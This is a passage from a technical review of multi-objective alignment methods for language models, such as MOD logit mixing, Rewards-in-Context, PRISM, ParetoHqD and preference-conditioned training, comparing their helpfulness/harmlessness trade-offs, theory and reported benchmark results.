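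This is a deliberately hard case because the two prompts call for mostly different names and the completions are short. Chan and colleagues used ten copies and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for database queries, school mathematics and similar tasks. For products, closer approximations to exact mixing mostly had higher accuracy. They did not test helpfulness against harmlessness, where the error could plausibly matter. For example, many refusals and helpful answers begin with "I", so experts trained for the two objectives may agree on that word and then continue in opposite ways.

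### How errors in the experts carry over

Even exact mixing inherits the experts' mistakes. Shi and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let $V$ be the mixture's penalised weighted reward divided by $\beta$, and $V^*$ the highest possible value. Then

$$V^* - V \;\le\; 2\,e^{C}\,\mathcal{L}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the largest difference, across all experts and responses, between an expert's log probability and the ideal expert's. $C$ is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to each expert, real or ideal. (The training penalty uses the divergence in the opposite direction.) If the experts are perfect, both $\mathcal{L}$ and the loss are zero.

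The bound is too loose to be a useful prediction for real models. A response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so an error of 0.05 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 10 over 200 tokens. With $C$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the bound then allows a loss of about 40 reward points, while the scores in these experiments typically differ by one or two. The bound also covers only whole-response mixing, so the error from mixing at the token level is additional.

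Mixing can do better than the worst case because the experts' errors can cancel. Apart from a constant, the error in the mixture's log probability is the weighted average of the experts' errors. If two experts have independent errors of the same typical size, an even mixture has errors about 30% smaller. Errors that both experts share, perhaps because they trained on the same narrow set of prompts, do not shrink.

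Mixing can also require the experts to continue unfamiliar text, where their probabilities may be least reliable. Each expert learned from its own responses or from a fixed dataset, but during mixing it has to continue text that the combined experts generated.

### Why the penalty is necessary

The derivation depends on the KL penalty. Without a penalty of this kind, no rule for combining experts can work in general, as Shi and colleagues show using an example with four responses and two possible sets of rewards.

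| Response | Rewards in case 1 | Rewards in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

Without a penalty, the first expert always gives response 1 and the second gives response 2 in both cases. With even weighting, the best choice is response 4 in case 1 and response 3 in case 2. Because the experts are the same in both cases, a rule based only on the experts cannot determine which compromise is better. Scaling up the rewards can make the resulting loss arbitrarily large.

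With the KL penalty, each expert gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, because the penalty's slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The ratio of a response's probability under the expert to its probability under the reference model then determines its reward up to a constant. Several other penalties share this slope property, and each has its own mixing rule. For example, the rule for the KL divergence in the opposite direction is a weighted harmonic mean of the experts' probabilities. Total variation and chi-squared, two other common measures of the distance between distributions, lack the property, so Shi and colleagues advise against them.

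A very weak penalty is nearly as bad as none. In the three-response example at $\beta$ = 0.05, each expert should give the compromise a probability of about one in nine million. The product would still favour the compromise, but only if both probabilities were accurate. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using responses it has just generated, and an expert this extreme would almost never generate the compromise, so training would have little chance to correct an error in its probability. Experts trained with a stronger penalty may score lower on their own objectives but still produce a better mixture.

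### Tests against averaging and retraining

Shi and colleagues used three pairings of data and training method to compare MOD with parameter averaging and with retraining. MOD and parameter averaging used the same experts in each pairing.

For the Reddit summary experiment, two Llama-2-7B experts were trained with PPO, one for general quality and one for faithfulness. Each run lasted 100 batches, and the retrained multi-objective RLHF baseline used the same settings. MOD's front was generally above those of parameter averaging and multi-objective RLHF across eleven weightings and 2,000 test prompts.

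On the assistant task, MOD used the same helpfulness, harmlessness and humour experts as the averaging tests. It clearly outperformed parameter averaging on all three pairs of objectives, but did worse than retraining when trading harmlessness against humour.

The safety experiment used DPO instead of PPO to train two experts from Alpaca-7B, one on helpfulness comparisons from BeaverTails and one on harmlessness comparisons. On 200 test prompts, MOD generally scored above parameter averaging and slightly below MODPO, whose scores were averaged over three training runs.

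The next table adds MOD to the earlier comparison between parameter averaging and a lottery over the three assistant experts. It shows the weighted sums of scores for all ten mixed weightings, with weights in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, humour.

| Weighting | MOD | Parameter averaging | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
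| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.06 |

MOD's 12.8% lead over parameter averaging is at the even weighting, where it scores 0.44 against 0.39. The percentage means little because the scores have an arbitrary zero point. If every score were one point higher, the same gap would be 3.6%. The results across all ten weightings are better evidence. MOD is ahead of parameter averaging at seven and behind at three, all of which give helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. It beats the lottery at nine and ties at the tenth. This roughly matches the theory, in which the ideal mixture has a higher penalised reward than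 any lottery between the same experts.

Parameter averaging usually gave more helpfulness than the lottery, but MOD gave less at eight of the ten weightings and more harmlessness at nine. At the even weighting, MOD scored 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.50 for harmlessness, while averaging scored 0.49 and 0.22. This is probably because a product gives the most influence to whichever expert is most certain. If one expert gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.9, their evenly weighted product is only 0.03, so an expert that puts nearly all its probability on a refusal can rule out most other openings.

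Shi and colleagues also tested MOD with imperfect experts by deliberately stopping the training of three Mistral-7B models early. The experts were trained for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, three of the five qualities rated in the HelpSteer dataset. With the usual KL penalty, the even mixture scored higher than each expert on that expert's own objective, for example 67.3 against 66.7 for helpfulness. A mixture could hardly beat perfect experts in this way, so the result is consistent with the experts' errors partly cancelling. However, the margins are small, and with two of the other penalties the mixture's average over the five qualities was below that of the best expert.

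MOD can also combine models that have no common reference model, a case the theory does not cover. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. When the coding model had a weight of 0.75, the mixture solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and also did better on two reasoning tests and a toxicity test. But the even mixture solved only 22.0% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. Mixing unrelated models can weaken an ability that all of them have, so a developer would need to test each weighting before offering it.

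### What it means when a mixture beats retraining

If the mixture truly scores higher than the retrained model on the penalised weighted reward for Reddit summaries, then the retrained model fell short of the optimum that both methods share by at least the difference in their scores. The result is not evidence that mixing models can produce better trade-offs than training can.

There is good reason to expect such a shortfall, because conflict between objectives shrinks the differences in the weighted reward but not those in the individual rewards. In the three-response example, each expert trains on rewards that differ by up to two points, while the run for the even weighting trains on weighted rewards of 1, 1 and 1.2. That signal is ten times weaker, and noise in the reward models or in sampling can easily hide it. The experts can therefore learn quickly where a retrained model learns slowly,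 and the formula then combines them to reach the compromise. Retraining would catch up with enough steps, but 100 batches may not be enough. Mixing also partly cancels the experts' independent errors, an advantage that a single retrained model lacks.

The other possibility is that the mixture has moved further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues say they could not measure this distance, since MOD picks responses without defining a distribution to sample from, and they print example responses as reassurance. They could have used the average log probability of each method's responses under the reference model as a substitute. Without such a figure, the Reddit result does not show whether retraining stopped too early or the mixture incurred a higher penalty for its distance from the reference model.

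A mixture that scores below a retrained model is just as hard to interpret. MOD's lower scores on harmlessness and humour could come from token-level errors, poor experts or a difference in the penalty. A developer could separate these causes by decoding a sample of prompts with sequential Monte Carlo. If the scores rise to the retrained model's level, the experts were good enough and the stepwise rule caused the gap.

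Tuning can change the ranking too. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison between MOD and MODPO on BeaverTails with the same public reward models, but with 500 test questions, different training settings, and Llama-2-7B instead of Alpaca-7B. This time MOD outperformed MODPO, parameter averaging and DPO loss weighting, both on BeaverTails and on HelpSteer. MOD and MODPO aim at the same model, so the reversal probably reflects how close each training run came to it rather than a difference between the two principles.

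### Using the mixture to train better experts

Several groups have built on MOD. *Merge and Guide* (2025) names it as the closest earlier work. It also merges the models' parameters and adds value models, which estimate future reward and adjust the next-token scores. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) drops the user's weighting and protects the worst-served objective instead. Two other methods use the mixture during training to improve the experts.

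Li and colleagues' method, SIPO, addresses a lack of compromise responses in the training data. In 54% of the BeaverTails pairs they used, one response is more helpful and the other is less harmful. Like the first two responses in the three-response example, such a pair trains each expert to prefer one extreme and contains no compromise. If all pairs were like this, the two experts would learn opposite rewards, which would cancel in an even mixture and return the reference model.

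SIPO creates the missing compromises in four steps:

1. Train one DPO expert per objective, and use MOD to write new responses at several weightings.
2. Have the mixed model criticise each response and then rewrite it.
3. Keep a rewritten response only if the experts' implied rewards put it above both original responses on every objective.
4. Train the experts further to prefer the new response to both originals, then mix them again with MOD.

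On BeaverTails, Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, and SIPO's front was above plain MOD's. But the selected responses were less balanced than intended. Outside reward models scored them as far more harmless than the originals but 0.4 points less helpful than the responses annotators had preferred for helpfulness, so the experts' implied rewards are evidently an unreliable filter. When Li and colleagues replaced the conflicting pairs with ones where both objectives agreed, SIPO brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD without extra training. This supports their explanation that the benefit comes from resolving conflicts and not just from more training.

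PRISM goes further by using the mixture throughout reinforcement learning. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train one "positive" branch for each reward and a single "negative" branch that learns which responses fail on any of them. All the branches share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. The mixture is

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \frac{\prod_{k}\pi^{+}_k(y|x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^{-}(y|x)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1,$$

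so text that the negative branch finds likely becomes less likely. In each round, the mixture writes the responses, every positive branch learns from its own reward, and the resulting mixture serves as the reference model for the next round. Updates from the negative branch change only its prefix, which keeps the shared model from learning bad behaviour.

This design addresses the problem of unfamiliar text, because the branches learn from responses written by the mixture. When each branch instead learned from its own responses, accuracy on a tool-use benchmark fell from 53.5% to 52.5% by one standard and from 36.2% to 34.6% by a stricter one. These differences are modest, and Liang and colleagues give no results for repeated runs. PRISM still combines logits token by token, so the error from ignoring later disagreement remains.

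Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for helpfulness and harmlessness, comparing PRISM with three methods that combine the rewards before each update: GRPO on the sum of the rewards, GRPO on their product, and GDPO, which puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them.

| Test prompts | Best baseline (helpful, harmless) | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03, 3.49 | 3.17, 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03, 4.03 | 3.14, 4.15 |
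| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79, 6.34 | 4.86, 6.36 |

PRISM is ahead on both objectives for every set of prompts, though only barely on the last. The three baselines have almost identical results, so the advantage probably comes from separating the branches rather than from a better formula for combining the rewards. This fits the explanation for MOD's lead on Reddit summaries, which is that a model trained on the combined reward gets a weaker signal than separate experts do.

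The reported gains are larger on science questions, where the rewards were for correct answers and correct formatting. Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but they use an average of 58.45 on one benchmark where the three underlying scores average 47.62. Correcting the average would reduce the lead to 2.6 points. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B the lead is 17.8 points, most of it from better formatting.

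Liang and colleagues have not yet shown that PRISM can produce a whole trade-off front. They tested three coefficient settings on the tool-use task, each favouring one of three rewards, and each reward's measure was highest at the setting that favoured it. They did not plot trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, or compare PRISM with MOD or parameter averaging. The results strengthen the case that mixing can outperform training on a combined reward at a fixed balance, but they do not show how well PRISM serves users who want different balances.

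## Training one model to follow target reward values

In reward-conditioned training, the model learns by imitating responses whose prompts include their scores, so it needs no reinforcement learning. Users can then ask for high scores by including them in the prompt.

### How Rewards-in-Context works

The best-known version is Rewards-in-Context (RiC), by Yang and colleagues. It starts with an offline stage that uses an existing dataset:

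1. Score every response with every reward model, and standardise each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Add the scores to the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, with a marker in front of each to identify the reward.
3. Fine-tune the model to predict the response from the extended prompt.

Bad responses are useful here, because a response that scores −2 for helpfulness shows the model what −2 looks like. The developer doesn't need to filter the data or collect comparisons. The difficulty is that few responses in the dataset score well on conflicting objectives, so RiC adds one or more online rounds:

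1. Pick random prompts and attach ambitious targets, with the maximum for every reward except one and a random value for that one.
2. Let the model write the responses, and score them.
3. Discard any response that is below the 70th percentile on every reward.
4. Fine-tune on the rest, labelled with the scores they actually received, together with filtered examples from the original data.

The relabelling means that a response that misses its target is still a correct example of the scores it did receive.

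### From a weighting to target scores

Users have a weighting in mind, but RiC needs target scores. Under the obvious linear mapping, half the weight becomes a target halfway between the lowest and highest scores. If standardised scores run from −4 to 4, a user with an even weighting would then be asking for (0, 0), an average response from the dataset.

Yang and colleagues derive a better mapping from a simplified picture of the front. They rescale each target to a number $z_i$ between 0 and 1, assume that a combination is attainable if $\sum_i z_i^p \le 1$ for some $p > 1$, and maximise the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i z_i$. The solution is

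$$z_i = \frac{w_i^{1/(p-1)}}{\Big(\sum_j w_j^{p/(p-1)}\Big)^{1/p}}.$$

At $p = 2$, the assumed front for two objectives is a quarter circle. As $p$ grows, the front approaches the corner of a square, and the solution approaches the maximum for every objective, whatever the weighting. That would leave users with no control, so Yang and colleagues use a different rule as RiC's default. With $M$ objectives, any objective with a weight $w_i$ of at least $1/M$ gets the maximum, and the others get $z_i = M w_i$.

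| Weighting | Linear | $p = 2$ | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (2.4, −2.4) | (3.8, −2.1) | (4, −0.8) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1.7, 1.7) | (4, 4) |

In their tests, the default rule and $p = 2$ gave very similar fronts, both better than the linear mapping's. Since the two rules set quite different target scores at the even weighting, the model probably responds to the general direction of a target rather than its exact values.

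With three objectives, the default rule also assigns the same target to some different weightings, such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.2).

### When no response matches the target

If standardised scores follow a bell curve, only about 3 responses in 100,000 score above 4 on a given reward. For an even weighting, the default rule sets a target of 4 on both rewards, but practically no responses score that high on two conflicting rewards.

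A model that imitated its data perfectly would follow Bayes' rule. If $a$ is the list of target scores, then

$$P(y|x,a) \;\propto\; P(y|x)\,P(a|x,y).$$

The first factor is how common the response is in the data, and the second is the probability that it receives the target scores. If no response to the prompt has those scores, the right-hand side is zero for every response and the formula gives no answer. The model's output then depends on how it happens to generalise.

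In an invented scoring of responses to the risky question from earlier, a refusal gets (2, −1) for (harmlessness, helpfulness), a cautious answer gets (1, 1) and a full answer gets (−1, 2). Both rewards run from −1 to 2, so an even weighting becomes a request for (2, 2). If the model picks the response with scores closest to that target, it gives the cautious answer, which also has the highest weighted sum.

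For the weighting (0.75, 0.25), the default rule sets the target to (2, 0.5). The cautious answer is still the closest, at a distance of 1.12 versus 1.50 for the refusal, but the refusal has the higher weighted sum, 1.25 versus 1. The $p = 2$ mapping sets the target to (1.85, −0.05), which is closest to the refusal. The choice of mapping can therefore determine whether the user gets the best response.

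A real model may not choose responses by distance. In this example, a harmlessness score of 2 appears only with refusals and a helpfulness score of 2 only with full answers. If asked for both scores, the model might refuse, answer in full, or start with a refusal and then answer.

Whether a target is attainable also depends on the prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. That may be impossible, although the same scores could be realistic for a question with a one-word answer. RiC uses the same range for every prompt, and Yang and colleagues leave prompt-dependent targets to future work.

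### Ratings, directions and symbols in the prompt

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from NVIDIA, is a close predecessor of RiC. It writes whole-number ratings from 0 to 9 into the prompt for seven attributes, including quality, humour and creativity. The ratings come from a separate language model trained on human ratings. After a first round of imitation, the main model writes new responses with quality set to 9. A second round trains it on these responses and their newly predicted ratings. The other ratings in each request come from combinations that occur in the data, so SteerLM avoids RiC's most extreme requests. Yang and colleagues object that SteerLM is not designed to reach the best trade-offs, and that its coarse scale may make it harder to extrapolate to higher rewards.

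Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 grade a 43-billion-parameter model's responses to 80 prompts against ChatGPT-3.5's. Adding human ratings to the training prompts raised the relative score from 79.7% to 96.2%, while the round of new responses raised it only from 103.7% to 104.2%. Control was uneven, as the model told a joke on request with humour set to 9 but said it didn't know any at 6 or below.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that SteerLM's training includes no check that a response has the requested ratings. The paper describes a revised version, SteerLM 2.0, that samples several responses for each request and trains the model towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule.

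Wang and colleagues avoid unattainable targets with a different method, directional preference alignment (DPA). The prompt contains a direction in reward space, a list of numbers whose squares sum to 1. The model writes 16 responses for a direction, and the developer trains it to imitate the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards. One of the 16 is always the best, so every direction gives the model a response to learn from. In the example above, DPA would select the refusal for the weighting (0.75, 0.25) if it was among the samples. DPA is therefore a form of preference-conditioned training, but it learns by imitation.

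Wang and colleagues use negative numbers in a direction to ask for brevity. They trained Mistral-7B on directions from pure helpfulness to an equal emphasis on helpfulness and brevity. The first batch of responses came from a SteerLM model because the starting model could not follow directions. They ran four rounds of about 60 GPU hours each, and every round improved the front. When the reward model used in training scored the responses, DPA's front dominated those of SteerLM and an ordinary DPO model from the first round on. When GPT-4-turbo judged them instead, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo score responses by different criteria.

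In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models interpret numbers too poorly for RiC's targets to work reliably. They build a library of utility functions, each combining the rewards differently, and label every training response with the function that ranks it highest relative to other responses. The prompt then contains only that function's index, and training follows the same offline and online stages as RiC. A user can also rate a few example responses, and the method picks the function that best fits those ratings. However, the library limits how many distinct trade-offs the model can offer.

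### How RiC compared with reinforcement learning

In 2024, Yang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to compare RiC with rewarded soups and with training a separate model for each weighting. They tested two pairs of objectives on HH-RLHF and two on Reddit summaries, evaluating RiC and rewarded soups at weightings 0.1 apart. RiC had the best front on all four pairs, although two of its models had no online rounds. On the HH-RLHF pairs, training a separate model for each weighting consistently beat rewarded soups.

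RiC also used far less compute, as these figures for two HH-RLHF objectives show.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Per-weighting training, five models | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded soups, two experts | 622.7 |
| RiC, offline stage only | 54.0 |
| RiC, one online round | 103.6 |
| RiC, two online rounds | 153.2 |

RiC with two online rounds used about 10% of the compute needed to train a separate model for each weighting, and 25% of that needed for rewarded soups. These percentages depend on how much compute reinforcement learning takes, which here was about 300 GPU hours per model. In the more recent BeaverTails comparison by Lee and colleagues, RiC took 20.1 GPU hours, a fifth of the total for eleven separately trained models but slightly more than rewarded soups.

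The comparison of fronts is seriously confounded because RiC started from the original Llama-2 model, while both baselines started from a version that had already learned to imitate the preferred responses. On Reddit summaries, this earlier training had made the model less faithful to the posts, and reinforcement learning did little to reverse this. Yang and colleagues suggest that RiC did better because it kept the original model's strengths. The summary results therefore partly reflect the different starting models. A KL penalty, which RiC does not have, also limited the baselines' rewards.

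Yang and colleagues also tested RiC's components. The offline stage alone produced a good front, and the online rounds improved it. Filtering the new responses helped only slightly, perhaps because the filter keeps a response in the top 30% for harmlessness however unhelpful it is, but rejects a balanced response at the 65th percentile on both objectives.

### ParetoHqD: imitating a hundred good examples

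The offline stage spends most of its effort on mediocre responses, since these make up most of the data. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, instead use about a hundred examples per weighting, all close to the dataset's own Pareto front. They train a separate model for each weighting, so the prompt contains no scores:

1. Collect the responses that no other response in the dataset dominates, then the next layer, and so on until there are enough.
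2. Draw a line from the ideal point, which combines the highest score on every objective, towards a compromise that depends on the weighting.
3. Fine-tune the model on the 100 collected responses closest to that line.
4. Have three of the resulting models answer 10,000 prompts, repeat the selection on their responses, and fine-tune each weighting's model on 50 more.

The method was compared with five others on harmlessness and helpfulness, using the HH-RLHF dataset. A response counts as collapsed if it repeats a short phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words.

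| Method | Weightings | Hypervolume | GPU hours | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 0.7526 | 55.9 | 7% |
| RiC | 11 | 0.6325 | 132.5 | 42% |
| MODPO | 5 | 0.5074 | 514.2 | 14% |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 5 | 0.3777 | 2,272.8 | 35% |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 0.3605 | 923.7 | 31% |
| Next-token mixing | 11 | 0.3545 | 923.7 | 50% |

ParetoHqD has the best front and uses the least compute. Most of that compute goes to generating new responses, so each further weighting adds only about 0.8 GPU hours for two rounds of fine-tuning, although the developer has to store another model. The two methods tested at five weightings are at a disadvantage on hypervolume, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

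The collapse rates are more troubling. RiC has the second-highest hypervolume even though more than two fifths of its responses are repetitive or nearly empty, so the reward models evidently do not penalise such text enough. The original Llama-2 model collapsed on only 19% of prompts. Baselines that collapse this often also provide little evidence of what well-tuned reinforcement learning could achieve.

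Gu and colleagues attribute the collapse to weighted sums, which they think teach the model conflicting patterns, but their ablation suggests that the cause is the amount and quality of the data. When they selected the hundred examples by weighted sum, the collapse rate after the first stage was 6.7%, compared with 6.1% when they selected by distance from the line. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset gave 35.7%. Selecting by distance did produce a wider front.

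If examples are selected by comparing scores across prompts, most may come from prompts where the objectives conflict little, because a friendly answer to an innocent question can easily score well on both. The model would then learn little from them about the cases where the trade-off matters.

### What imitation depends on

Online rounds are the main reply to the objection that imitation can only reproduce what is in the data. They extend the range, but only through responses the current model already produces occasionally. If the offline model never writes a good compromise for some kind of prompt, filtering cannot select one.

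RiC also performs poorly when two rewards tend to rise together. Yang and colleagues tested pairs with correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, and neither produced a clear front. They suggest that the model learned the correlation and then relied mainly on one reward. Such data contain few examples where one reward is high and the other low, so the model has little chance to learn the effect of each target separately.

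Both RiC and SteerLM require each reward's range in advance, as Lee and colleagues note. Yang and colleagues set the limits at the extremes of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, usually around ±4, so that a few outliers in the dataset don't distort the targets. This is reasonable for normally distributed rewards but harder to justify for a classifier's output, such as the humour score, which may have a hard upper limit well under 4 standard deviations above the mean.

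The reward models that labelled the data define what each target means, so replacing one of them or adding an objective requires scoring the dataset again and retraining the model. A developer who combines experts can instead train one new expert and keep the rest. The model can also learn a reward model's quirks along with the intended quality, and RiC's results collapsed when Lee and colleagues scored its responses with reward models that had not been used in its training.

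## Training one model to follow a stated weighting

Preference-conditioned training puts the weighting in the model's input and trains the model to maximise the reward for that weighting. This avoids reward-conditioned training's reliance on imitation and on target scores that the model may be unable to achieve. It also trains the model directly on intermediate trade-offs, as training a separate model for each weighting does, but in a single run.

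### The training loop

Most of these methods repeat four steps:

1. Draw a weighting at random.
2. Have the model write responses with that weighting in its input.
3. Score the responses with every reward model, and add up the scores according to the same weighting.
4. Update the model so that the better responses become more likely at that weighting.

Over many rounds, the loop maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, J_m(\theta, w)\right],$$

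usually minus the KL penalty. Here $J_m(\theta, w)$ is the average score on objective $m$ when the model with parameters $\theta$ receives weighting $w$, and $p$ is the distribution from which the developer draws the weightings.

If the model's behaviour at one weighting had no effect on its behaviour at any other, maximising the objective would give the best possible model at every weighting, whatever the choice of $p$, as long as $p$ covered them all. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves that its conditioned model recovers the whole Pareto front, but the proof assumes that one model can reach the optimum at every weighting, which is in doubt. Real models share parameters across weightings and get limited training, so $p$ matters a good deal.

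The weighting in step 2 has to match the one in step 3. Karouzos and Aletras tested this with LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B. With matching weightings, average helpfulness and harmlessness each varied by more than 1.9 across eleven settings. When they varied the weighting during generation but always rewarded an even balance, the scores varied by only about 0.1. When they varied the rewards but always generated with an even weighting, the scores varied by 0.14 and 0.17. In that case the input never changes, so it doesn't indicate which balance will be rewarded, and the model learns an average one.

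### Where the weighting enters the model

The simplest place to state the weighting is the prompt. MO-ODPO, by Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, adds a line with each objective's name and share. MOC, by He, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *One Model for All*, uses a short marker for each objective, followed by its share. MAESTRO, by Lee and colleagues, states the shares in a sentence and adds a description of every objective. Its description of humour specifies brief, casual replies, which the humour reward model scores highly. Prompt conditioning leaves the network unchanged and adds only a few tokens to each query, but the model has to learn what the numbers mean.

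Other methods build the weighting into the parameters. In *Conditional Language Policy* (CLP), Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) keep separate versions of some parameters for each objective and combine them according to the weighting. According to Gupta and colleagues, CLP steers better when the prompt also contains the weighting. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) places this combination of parameters in the attention layers.

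Panacea uses an adapter that writes the change to a parameter matrix $W_0$ as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value:

$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top + s\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, u_{k+m} v_{k+m}^\top.$$

The patterns with strengths $\sigma_j$ are the same for every user. Each objective also has its own pattern, whose strength is the objective's share times a learned scale $s$. Without $s$, these patterns could be much stronger than the common ones, whose strengths were typically between 0.00001 and 0.01 in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

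LambdaMix gives each objective a whole adapter, the product of two thin matrices $B_m$ and $A_m$, and adds the adapters in the proportions of the weighting:

$$W(w) = W_0 + c\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, B_m A_m,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Because the mixture writes the responses, every adapter with a positive share learns from all the rewards.

In both formulas, the parameters for an intermediate weighting lie on the straight line between those for the extremes, exactly as in parameter averaging, but the developer trains the mixtures too. In the two-parameter example used to explain Bone Soups, averaging two single-objective experts gives a weighted reward of −3.50 at the even weighting, where the best possible is −2.60. If the developer instead chooses the line that maximises the weighted reward averaged over all weightings, the even weighting gets −2.65. The rewards at the extremes drop from 0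 to −0.53 and −0.13, but the average shortfall from the best possible model shrinks from 0.51 to 0.05. A prompt-conditioned model is not confined to a line, so it could in principle remove the remaining shortfall.

| Method | Where the weighting enters | Update | Training weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | Combined parameters | Reinforcement learning | Uniform at random |
| Panacea | Singular values | RLHF, DPO or imitation | Uniform, with extra draws at the extremes |
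| MO-ODPO | Prompt | DPO on new pairs | Random, with a tuned spread |
| MOC | Prompt | PPO plus a matching term | Eleven fixed weightings |
| MAESTRO | Prompt | PPO | Random, shifting towards those served worst |
| LambdaMix | Adapter mixture | GRPO | Four, starting even and moving apart |

### Early comparisons

The first papers reported large gains. Zhong and colleagues tested Panacea with up to ten objectives and found that its fronts were better and more evenly spaced than those of earlier methods, including rewarded soups. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues reported that CLP Pareto-dominated the best methods of mid-2024. Later tests by other groups did not reproduce Panacea's lead. CLP's lead is harder to assess because Karouzos and Aletras implemented only its prompt-conditioned variant, not the version that combines parameters, which LambdaMix resembles.

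MO-ODPO replaces the reinforcement learning update with DPO. The model generates two responses for a given weighting, the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards is labeled as preferred, and the model trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries, giving every method about the same compute. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of rewarded soups, RiC and a prompt-conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning.

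MO-ODPO did not dominate the front from averaging two experts trained with online DPO. Those experts reached the highest score on each objective, and averaging them gave the widest front but worse compromises between the objectives. Part of MO-ODPO's lead over rewarded soups may therefore come from the update rule instead of the conditioning. When a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judged the responses, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percentage points above the baselines'. The lead was smallest against the prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning model.

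On summaries, MO-ODPO's front was narrow after one pass through the data but became much wider with further training. RiC's front was wide early on but then stopped improving. A prompt-conditioned method can therefore seem unresponsive to the weighting if it is trained only briefly.

Lee and colleagues could not get MO-ODPO to work on LLaMA-2-7B with adapters. Even after several more training passes, the points on the front stayed bunched together. They point out that the DPO loss uses only which response is preferred, not by how much. If one response is better on both objectives, it is preferred at every weighting, and the model learns nothing from the pair about how the weightings differ. The starting model must therefore already produce pairs in which each response is better on a different objective. The original experiments trained all the parameters of a larger model, which may be why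 they succeeded.

### MOC: matching the rewards to the weighting

He and colleagues care about control as well as reward. MOC maximises the weighted objective minus a penalty,

$$c_1 \sum_m w_m J_m - c_2 \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\bar r, w) - \phi\big), \qquad c_1 + c_2 = 1,$$

where $\bar r$ lists the average rewards, MSE is their mean squared distance from the shares, and $\phi$ is a tolerance. At each step, MOC chooses $c_1$ and $c_2$ to find a direction that improves both terms, if there is one. An approximation keeps the cost close to that of ordinary RLHF, and a 7-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU.

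The penalty is questionable when the rewards have an arbitrary scale. At the weighting (1, 0), a model with average rewards of (1, 0) has no penalty, while one with (2, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.625 even though it is better on both objectives.

On HH-RLHF, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.3 for RiC, 9.0 for per-weighting training and 8.9 for rewarded soups. For humour and helpfulness, MOC had 14.2, more than twice any baseline's. However, the per-weighting models covered only five weightings, while MOC was trained and tested on the same eleven. On four random sets of weightings that MOC had not seen, its points still dominated RiC's in most cases. The rank correlation between requested and delivered balance was 1.00 for MOC on both pairs, but rewarded soups had 1.00 and 0.96, so this measure hardly separates the two methods.

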